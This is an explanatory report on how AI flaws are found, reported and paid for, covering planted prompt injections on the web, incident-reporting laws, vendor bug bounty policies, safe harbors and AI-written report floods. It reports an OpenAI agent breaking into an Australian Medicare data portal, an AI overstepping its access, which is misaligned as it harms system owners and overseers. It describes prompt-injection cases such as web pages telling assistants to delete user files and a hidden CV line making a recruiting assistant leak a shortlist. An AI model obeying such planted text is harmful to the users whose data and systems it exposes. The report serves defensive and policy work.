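Most people would not call much of this an attack. In the archive, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in third-party material that sites carried, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in user posts such as comments. Across all the sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. One of the most common is only an instruction to return random numbers. The count also depends heavily on a few operators, since one template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

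The team then tested whether such text works by asking 13 models to summarize pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low, but the instructions were mostly crude, and nobody adapted them to the models tested.

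Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for known prompt injection patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's report as saying that most of the people who wrote the prompts seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google did not find the advanced methods that researchers publish.

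According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It is hard to judge the danger from the percentage alone, because a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. The security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools, though copying from a popular blog post could produce the same pattern.

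Both scans would miss an attacker who avoids familiar phrases. This is a serious gap, since the contests and adaptive tests showed that rewording gets attacks past filters. Public web archives also leave out private email, shared documents and CVs, the kinds of material involved in EchoLeak and the recruiting example. Google left social media for a separate study. The scans are good evidence that crude planted instructions exist on the open web but are rare there, and poor evidence about targeted attacks. A scan also cannot show whether an agent read a page and obeyed it. Only the company running the agent could check that in its logs.

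### Laws that require reports

A law can require the companies that hold those logs to report what they find. The table shows the status of four such laws in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What a company must report | First deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty since September 11, 2026 | Vulnerabilities under active attack, and severe security incidents affecting a product | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
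| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
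| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is the only one of the four written for ordinary vulnerabilities. After the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer has to send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty begins when the manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so a researcher's private report of a flaw is not enough. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, so by its account the act would not have required a report even if it had applied at the time. Because the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, it also gives companies some reason not to search their logs thoroughly for signs of exploitation.

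The act covers products with digital elements, including the remote processing they need to work. It may therefore cover the servers behind an AI phone app. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a browser, which probably excludes many recruiting assistants.

The AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) have agreed to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

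Another part of the AI Act would require providers of high-risk systems, such as recruiting software, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. For uses such as recruitment, they would then start in December 2027 at the latest.

California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 (2025) covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke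 it. Almost none of the jailbreaks and prompt injections in the research literature would qualify. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The public sees little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. New York's office is also due to publish annual reports. The AI Act creates no public register of serious incidents involving general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act provides for more disclosure than these laws. Manufacturers have to inform affected users, and ENISA can add a publicly known vulnerability to the EU's database once a fix is available, if the manufacturer agrees.

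Confidentiality may make companies' reports more candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about unfixed vulnerabilities. These reasons for confidentiality weaken after the fix, when other vendors could use the details to check their own products for the same flaw. An anonymized annual total doesn't include enough detail for them to do this.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

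The breach happened in June and the government heard about it in September, at least nine weeks later. New York's law will allow developers 72 hours to report an incident and California's allows 15 days, but both periods begin only once the developer knows about the incident. The nine weeks may include time when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done, which a reporting deadline would not have shortened.

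It is also doubtful that any of the four laws required a report. If the effects were minor, the breach probably did not reach California's threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks on a manufacturer's own product, but in this case the product was used to carry out the attack. If OpenAI did file a report in California, the public would not know, and SB 53 would not have required the state to tell Australia.

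Data breach laws usually require whoever holds the data to report a breach, but they can report only a breach they have noticed. In this case, the agent's developer was better placed to know about the breach. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agent has entered without permission would suit such cases better than requiring a confidential report to the developer's home regulator, because the owner can check what the agent read or changed.

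## What vendors accept, exclude and legally protect

Incident reporting laws apply once a company knows something has gone wrong. A researcher who finds a flaw before anyone exploits it depends on the vendor's own policy. That policy sets out where to send reports, which flaws the vendor accepts and whether it promises not to sue. Many AI vendors have no such policy, and the rest disagree about what counts as a flaw.

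### The policies of 264 vendors

For *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from lists by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Gartner's clients use these lists to choose products, so the sample favors established companies. A preliminary check suggested that smaller vendors had not yet adopted policies on AI flaws, so the figures for the whole industry are probably worse.

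The team searched bug bounty platforms, the vendors' own websites, search engines and a collection of security.txt files, in which a website can name its security contact. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a VDP and 8% gave only a contact such as an email address. The other 96 vendors (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. They may have missed a few, but a channel that hard to find is of little use. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

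Only 48 vendors (18%, or 29% of those with a channel) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by theme. Two of them independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (0.82 out of 1, after allowing for chance). One person then labeled the rest.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, does not mention AI in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues classify 115 vendors with such policies as silent. Of these, 49 use bounty platforms whose forms offer categories for AI flaws, so someone who finds a flaw can report it but can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept the report.

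The study classifies another 103 vendors as restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel at all. A startup that never set up a security address could do so in an afternoon. Tripadvisor, which declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, would have to change its mind. The remaining 46 vendors accept some AI reports or name another place to send them. (With the seven refusals, this makes 53 vendors that mention AI, not 48, so the categories are slightly loose.)

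### Which flaws the policies accept

The policies mention particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times. The table shows how often they accept some of them.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions that accept it | All mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 8 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 10 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 7 |
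| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 |

With numbers this small, one vendor's change of policy would move the rate for prompt injection by 7 percentage points and the rate for hallucination by 14. The rates also leave out every vendor that says nothing. The ten acceptances of prompt injection come from at most ten of the 264 vendors, or under 4%, so the 71% acceptance rate does not apply to AI vendors in general.

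Whether a vendor accepts a report can depend as much on its wording as on the flaw. Suppose a hidden line in a CV makes an AI recruiting assistant email its shortlist to a stranger. The finder could call this a prompt injection, a harmful output or access to other people's data. The table suggests that the last description is the most likely to be accepted. Policies accepted 29 of 32 mentions of a broken security goal, 40 of 58 mentions of an attack on a model and 25 of 50 mentions of a feature of generative AI, such as the content it writes.

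A finder who wants a vendor to accept a report therefore has reason to emphasize the leaked data and say little about the model. This may help the vendor's staff see the danger, but it makes prompt injections harder to count later, as does the general label on the EchoLeak record.

### Reasons for exclusion

Some vendors explained why they left things out. Eight wanted more evidence of harm, seven regarded the behavior as normal for a language model, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible.

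When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it gave the lack of a direct fix as a reason for excluding model safety issues. TechTarget quoted the program's page as saying that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". This is mostly true, since a developer may have to retrain a model to change how it responds. But prompt injection is also hard to fix, and policies accept reports of it far more often than reports of jailbreaks, so difficulty of repair can't explain the difference.

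A vendor that can't remove a flaw can still add a filter, take a tool away from an agent or warn its customers, so the difficulty of removing flaws is a poor reason to refuse reports. It is a better reason not to pay for every example. The DEF CON panel, for instance, soon stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

Google's point about the user's own session is stronger. A recruiter who gets the assistant to write a limerick harms nobody, whereas a stranger who plants text in a CV acts against the employer. However, a jailbreak may also harm people outside the conversation, such as those who receive a fraudulent email that the model wrote. OpenAI (2026) recognizes this for one extreme danger. Since July, it has run a private program that pays for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards.

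Whether an attack counts as reproducible depends partly on the threshold the vendor sets. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts prompt injection against its agents only if the behavior occurs at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easy to check, because five independent tries have a 97% chance of reproducing a flaw that occurs half the time. But an attack that works 20% of the time is also dangerous, because ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the attacker plants the prompt where 1,000 agents will read it, about 200 will follow it.

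A vendor could instead ask for the number of tries and successes, then run the same test itself. A rare flaw may take dozens of tries to show up, but a script can easily repeat a test that would be tedious to run by hand. The vendor could then weigh the success rate against the possible harm.

### Separate channels for safety reports

These objections suggest that safety flaws need different treatment from ordinary bugs, and some vendors already provide it. Piao and colleagues consider nine vendors the most supportive of AI reports, and five of those have a dedicated channel for AI reports. Another eight vendors, including GitHub and Dropbox, exclude such reports from their main programs but offer a form, an email address or another route, none of which carries a reward.

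Through a safety channel, a vendor can ask how often a failure occurs over many runs instead of asking for a single proof, and can send reports to the people who train models instead of those who repair servers. The vendor need not promise a fix for each report. If 40 people send in examples of an assistant marking down older applicants, the vendor may see a pattern that no single example would establish.

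The main argument against separate channels is that finders already struggle to choose between them. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Reports sent through an unpaid feedback form can also go unread. If vendors used one public form and sorted the reports themselves, finders would not have to choose. OpenAI comes close to this, because its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, but finders still choose a program first. The vendors' reasons therefore support separate evaluation and payment much better than they support refusing reports.

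### Incidents, research and scope

Piao and colleagues also asked whether policies cover the problems that occur in practice. They took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. About 26% of these involved discrimination or toxic content, 25% system failures or limitations, 15% misinformation and 11% privacy.

The first and third of these groups make up 41% of incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. Vendors' policies instead focus on issues such as data access and model extraction. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) each accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

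Academic security research has a similar emphasis. One review started with 359 AI papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, then excluded work on subjects such as detection and usability, leaving 260. More than half of these concerned adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction.

The incident database depends largely on news coverage, and journalists can see a false statement by a chatbot more easily than a stolen model. A company may never find out that someone has copied its model, or may prefer not to announce it. A vendor may also fix a flaw before it causes an incident. Security conferences publish security research, so papers on discrimination appear elsewhere. For these reasons, the comparison can't show that vendors and academics study the wrong problems, but it does show that bug bounty policies are a poor source of information about the harms that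 reach the news.

The study's evidence on timing is also uneven. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that they accepted reports of such attacks. The delay for prompt injection appears much shorter, partly because the paper dates Asana's acceptance of it to 2020. That date looks doubtful because the paper gives both March and June, and the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022. In any case, a vendor may have accepted a kind of flaw under its general terms long before naming it.

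### How policies have changed

The team used the Internet Archive and the change logs of bounty platforms to find 205 AI-related policy changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from scope. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Fifty-seven percent of the changes concerned which products or flaws were in scope.

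Microsoft made the most changes of any vendor in that period, mainly to how it evaluates and rewards reports. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. One category covers inputs that lead to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", so an attack that works only some of the time would not fit that category. As of January 2026, Google divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three in its main program for AI vulnerabilities. It sent reports of content violations elsewhere.

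Anthropic has taken a different position on jailbreaks. By 2025, it invited reports on any safety concern about Claude and ran a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The bounty did not cover every trick that produces one unwanted answer. Anthropic may have welcomed jailbreak reports because its developers could use them to improve the filters around the model.

OpenAI has widened the scope of its bug bounties in stages. Its 2023 program excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 covers several problems even if they are not security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that leaks a user's data after reading planted text, or a model that reveals proprietary information related to its reasoning. Jailbreaks remain out of scope except in private campaigns. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by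 case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, but an outsider can't easily judge the remedy. A finder can show that the recruiting assistant gives harmful advice without knowing whether its developer could stop it with a small change to a filter. In November, OpenAI also raised the rewards in its ordinary security program (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Higher pay for ordinary bugs may draw some researchers away from flaws that remain outside both public programs.

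### Twelve reporting systems

Even when a flaw is in scope, the finder has to complete a form to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems on the questions on their forms and what happens after submission. The table shows seven of these systems. Ranges mean that some questions appear only after certain answers.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
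| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, incident form | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, incident form | 15 | 53 | No |

The table includes all three systems that allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects a finder who fears a lawsuit or a banned account, but it makes it harder for the vendor to ask the finder questions or agree on a publication date.

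A short reporting form can omit details a developer may need to repair a flaw, such as which version of the model was involved, whether the finder used the website or another company's product, and in which country. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave these details to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients of reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

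The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The experts were mostly in North America and Europe and included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and three from bug bounty platforms. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

The resulting FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The finder first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which questions follow. For the hidden line in a CV, the finder would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and would then get questions about attackers. For an assistant that has already marked down older applicants without any attack, the finder would answer yes and then no, and would get questions about the harm.

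Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and asked for an "unknown" option, and the team improved the form in response. The trials did not measure whether people report more flaws when they have the form, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

### The 2025 proposal for shared reporting

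FLARE-AI grew out of a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and 33 co-authors published in 2025. They argued that a company's own testers and the contractors it chooses can't replace independent researchers. Longpre and Appel summarize the proposal as a set of changes for researchers, vendors and the organizations that coordinate between them.

Researchers would send a standard flaw report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy the flaw breaks. For unwanted output, the report would also give its frequency. Vendors would set up a broad reporting program that covers safety, accepts anonymous reports and keeps reporters informed during the repair. They would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that the researcher broke the program's rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report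 to everyone affected, from data suppliers to app makers, and would decide how long to wait before telling the public.

If the model behind four competing recruiting assistants has a flaw, the finder may know only one of the products, and its vendor may not say whose model it uses. Under the proposal, the finder would send one report and the center would work out who else needs it. This would make it much easier to tell all the vendors privately, which was the best option in the earlier example of a flaw that affected four vendors.

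One argument against creating a new system for AI flaws is that ordinary security policies already cover harms such as a prompt injection that leaks a customer's data. Piao and colleagues give this as one reading of their results, which show that most vendors have no AI-specific policy and that those with one are most willing to accept flaws that break a familiar security goal. The argument works well for prompt injection but not for discrimination, which a security team may have neither the duty nor the skills to assess.

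A broad scope is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as a flaw. One user may report a model for refusing to discuss a political subject, and another may report it for discussing the same subject. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a flaw depends on a choice about acceptable behavior, which others may dispute. Recording on a standard form which policy a response broke doesn't settle whether the policy is right.

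Sharing reports also carries a security risk, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers and each additional recipient could leak a report. FLARE-AI does not store reports on a central server. Finders can download their report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list. This removes the central target, but recipients still keep copies. Large companies may also benefit more from sharing than small ones, which have fewer people to connect the reports to their own systems.

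By late 2026, FLARE-AI provided parts of the proposal, including the standard report and a way to send it to several organizations, though only a few had signed up by July. It did not do the harder work of a coordination center, such as setting a publication date that several vendors would respect or deciding whether one of them deserved more time. CERT/CC already does this kind of work for software and has begun to handle AI flaws, so expanding its role may be easier than creating a new body.

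Bug bounty companies have also supported the proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets endorse independent testing, shared reports and legal protection. They have experience with many disclosure programs, but their endorsement is not independent evidence of demand, because they helped write the proposal and their employer sells the kind of service it recommends.

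### Legal risk and safe harbors

If a researcher tests an AI product without permission, the vendor may close the researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms of service. Prosecutors may regard the test as unauthorized access to a computer. Copyright law can apply if the researcher gets around a technical lock, and collecting evidence of some outputs may itself be a crime.

The last danger is greatest for sexual images of children, which some image models can generate. A researcher who saves such an image to prove the flaw may break the law by possessing it, and again by sending it to the vendor. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. The FLARE-AI form asks at the start whether the report involves such material. If it does, the form blocks the normal report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.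 The team also changed a heading from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to make the reporter admit to wrongdoing.

American researchers have had some protection from prosecution since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, a test for racial bias may not count as security research, though a test for leaked passwords clearly does. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

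US copyright law generally prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and HackerOne supported one for good-faith AI research. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected it on the office's advice. The office had concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban on bypassing locks. The decision did not make AI research illegal, but it left that control in place.

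In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had already asked AI companies to act, arguing that the companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. For many researchers, a ban is a more realistic worry than a lawsuit. A company can easily impose one, and it can end a project overnight. A safe harbor that covers only legal action would not prevent bans, so to be useful it must also protect researchers' accounts.

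Safe harbors are still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI include one, compared with only 18% of the others. Together, that is about a fifth of all 264 vendors. Policies that tell researchers to obey the law often do not help them either. Among the policies that do not mention AI, 36% had this requirement, but three-quarters of those named no particular law.

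In a July 2024 version of its bounty page, OpenAI promised legal safe harbor for research on model issues as well as security flaws, provided the researcher followed its policy. Most of the research on model issues would earn no reward. Separating legal protection from payment is useful because a vendor can decline to pay for a jailbreak without threatening the person who found it.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne page. They promise not to take legal action over such research and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over research the company authorized. A common text should also spare researchers from interpreting a different promise for every vendor.

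The safe harbor still depends on good faith, which can be hard to define. In guidance on its standard safe harbor for security research, HackerOne excludes research conducted for extortion, advises people to ask about borderline cases first, and says that both sides should look to common practice in security research if they disagree. That is harder in AI safety, where fewer practices are established. A researcher who sends 5,000 invented CVs to a recruiting assistant to measure discrimination may consider it a careful experiment, but the vendor may object to the fake accounts and the large computing bill.

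Anthropic's disclosure terms can conflict with good measurement. According to CyberScoop, researchers may take only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability may exist. One demonstration is enough for a bug in a login page, but repeated attempts would help to establish how often a prompt injection works. Longpre and Appel recommend including that information in reports about a system's output. Read literally, the terms could mean that a researcher who collects it loses their protection. A vendor could solve this by stating how many attempts it permits.

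Under the same terms, researchers must not disclose a vulnerability to the public or anyone else without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. This fits coordinated disclosure when one company has the flaw, but it works less well for a transferable flaw, because the finder also has to tell other vendors, which the terms treat as third parties.

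A safe harbor also covers only what the vendor can permit. The maker of a recruiting assistant can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that the AI laboratory whose model it uses will tolerate the same test. HackerOne's promise of support against claims by third parties may help, though that support could range from writing a letter to providing a lawyer. A researcher would need permission from both companies to be confident of keeping an account with each.

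### Whether protection leads to more reports

Safe harbors probably encourage people to report flaws, but none of these studies measured the effect. The 264-vendor study counted policies, not reports. It found that safe harbors are more common in policies that mention AI, probably because large vendors with experienced security teams tend to have more complete policies of every kind. The 2025 proposal relies on accounts of researchers who held back, which show that legal risk can matter but not how many reports it prevents.

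HackerOne's safe harbor could help test whether legal protection increases reporting of AI flaws. If companies adopt it at different times, a researcher could compare changes in the number of valid AI reports at companies that have adopted it with changes over the same period at companies that have not yet done so. The comparison would have to exclude companies that changed their rewards or scope in the same months, because those changes could also affect the number of reports. It should also count flaws that researchers post publicly without telling the vendor. If private reports rose and public posts fell by the same amount, the safe harbor would have changed where researchers reported flaws but not how many became known.

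## Bug bounties and the flood of AI-written reports

A safe harbor removes one reason to keep quiet about a flaw. Bug bounties encourage people to look for flaws by paying for them. The vendor decides which flaws earn money and how much, which influences what researchers look for. In 2026, AI tools made reports so quick to write that some programs cut their rewards or stopped accepting certain reports.

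### What bounties bought before AI tools

Early studies of bounties for ordinary software found them good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) looked at about three years of payments for flaws in two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Both programs compared well on cost with employing full-time security researchers.

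Those averages count only the rewards. They leave out the staff time spent checking reports, including those that earned no reward, and the unpaid hours of researchers who found nothing.

A bounty program also tends to turn up fewer flaws as it ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public programs on HackerOne. They found that a researcher's chance of discovering another flaw in the same program fell so fast that higher rewards could hardly make up for it. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to newly launched programs, where the easy flaws had not yet been found. A vendor that opens a bounty for a new AI product can expect a burst of attention followed by a decline, even if many flaws remain.

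Better tools can reverse the decline. In October 2025, the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, finished checking 809 possible problems that two AI tools had flagged. About 15% were real. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* (October 17, 2025) that he thought his team had made most of the easy fixes and saw "a diminishing return". Yet in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November.

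### What AI vendors pay for

OpenAI offered up to $20,000 when it opened its bug bounty in 2023 (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*) and to $172,000 in November 2026.

The latest rise left the maximum base reward for an exceptional critical finding at $100,000, according to Pogorelec, and bonuses make up the rest of the headline figure. Other critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex earn up to $30,000. Rewards below the exceptional tier rose more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupling on average. That increase probably affects more researchers than the headline figure, because few will ever find an exceptional flaw.

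OpenAI now multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and pays larger bonuses to regular contributors, who can climb five loyalty tiers. It also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. This counters researchers' tendency to move to other companies' new programs.

OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty paid at most $7,500 when it launched in March, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. A critical flaw in ChatGPT's ordinary software can earn four times as much. The safety program covers prompt injection against OpenAI's agents, agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, and ways around account bans, among other problems.

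Google and Meta have their own rules for rating AI flaws. As *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* describes, Google assesses both the impact of an attack and its probability, and Meta pays less if, for example, a flaw gives only "limited internal access". Contests run by Microsoft and Anthropic give some idea of the sums. Microsoft paid more than $1.6 million for flaws in its live products, and Anthropic, whose bounty is for universal jailbreaks, paid $55,000.

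Two other programs pay for reports of flaws in other organizations' products. Mozilla opened 0DIN in 2024 to buy jailbreaks and prompt injections that work on other companies' models, and Huntr pays for vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. Someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to sell it to 0DIN even if the model's vendor would refuse to pay for it.

In 2025, only 33 of the 264 vendors in that policy study published bounty rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used their ordinary reward scale, 9 paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and 4 paid less. The vendors with higher rewards for AI flaws often described their AI products as core assets. But no vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

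### How price, scope and secrecy steer researchers

Most programs pay for AI flaws on the same scale as other flaws, but researchers may still earn less from AI flaws because their income also depends on the chance of being paid at all.

Suppose a researcher has 40 hours to test an AI recruiting assistant. They could check whether a customer can open another firm's saved shortlist, or look for a hidden line in a CV that makes the assistant email its shortlist to a stranger. The hidden line is easier to find because language models respond to many kinds of wording, but it works in only 30% of runs. The vendor tries each reported prompt ten times and, like OpenAI's safety program, pays only if it works at least half the time, so this line has a 15% chance of passing. The other figures in the table are invented.

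| | Another firm's shortlist | Hidden line in a CV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of passing the vendor's test | 100% | 15% |
| Chance that it is new and in scope | 80% | 60% |
| Reward | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected pay | $2,400 | $405 |
| Expected pay per hour | $60 | $10 |

The hidden line pays a sixth as much per hour, although both flaws have the same price and the first is harder to find. To make the two equally attractive, the vendor would have to offer about $30,000 for the hidden line. It could get a similar result for free by changing the rule for accepting a report. If one success in ten tries were enough, the hidden line would pass 97% of the time, and its expected pay would rise to $66 an hour.

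A bug bounty program can pay nothing for reports that fall outside its scope. In May 2026, GitHub set out a policy of shared responsibility, under which users are responsible for the content they decide to trust. For example, GitHub does not generally treat a prompt injection as a failure of its own security if the user chose to give the material containing it to an AI tool. It still wants reports of attacks that get around a real control without the user having to trust anything malicious.

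This policy is reasonable when someone downloads a strange program and asks an AI tool to run it. It works less well for a product built to read strangers' text. An employer buys a recruiting assistant to open CVs from strangers, so rejecting reports because "the user chose to provide the CV" would rule out almost every prompt injection in the product. A researcher who reads such a policy will sensibly look for other kinds of flaws.

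Confidentiality also affects who takes part. An academic who needs to publish may avoid a program that lets the vendor decide when findings can be published, while someone who lives on bounties may not mind. Ten of the 264 vendors ran private programs and showed the scope only to invited researchers, so outsiders cannot tell what those researchers were allowed to test. A product with no publicly known flaws may be secure, or researchers may have found flaws that they are not allowed to disclose.

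### The economics of a bad report

Bounty programs pay for results, which used to limit the number of worthless reports because even a bad one took time to write. AI tools have removed most of that work. Suppose a person can produce a report in five minutes without checking it, and one report in 200 earns $2,000. Each report is then worth $10 on average, so the sender makes $120 an hour, twice the pay of the careful researcher in the example above.

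If the vendor's staff need an hour to check each report, they spend 200 hours for every one that earns a reward. At $75 an hour, the vendor pays $15,000 in staff time to find a $2,000 flaw. The early studies could leave out reviewing time without changing their conclusions much, but a study of a program in this position would have to include it.

Curl had roughly this problem in 2025, when the number of reports it received more than doubled and only about 5% of them proved to be vulnerabilities. The project ended its bounty at the start of February 2026, tried taking reports through GitHub, and returned to HackerOne in March without rewards. In *Daniel's week* of March 13, Stenberg (2026) noted that no reporter had since questioned the lack of payment.

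Reports then increased in both number and quality. By April, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). That share is at or above the 2024 level, before the flood. About another 43% of 2026 reports described real bugs that were not security problems. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

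Together, these rates show why better reports did not reduce the work. The table starts from 100 reports in 2025 and is approximate because the rates come from different parts of 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Other reports | 95 | 169, of which about 86 describe ordinary bugs |

The number of vulnerabilities to fix rose about sixfold, and the number of reports with no vulnerability also rose. In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The developers feared a flood of reports when they reopened in August, but only seven came in the first week, and they had confirmed one of them by August 8 (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). The break may have discouraged some people, or they may have sent their findings elsewhere.

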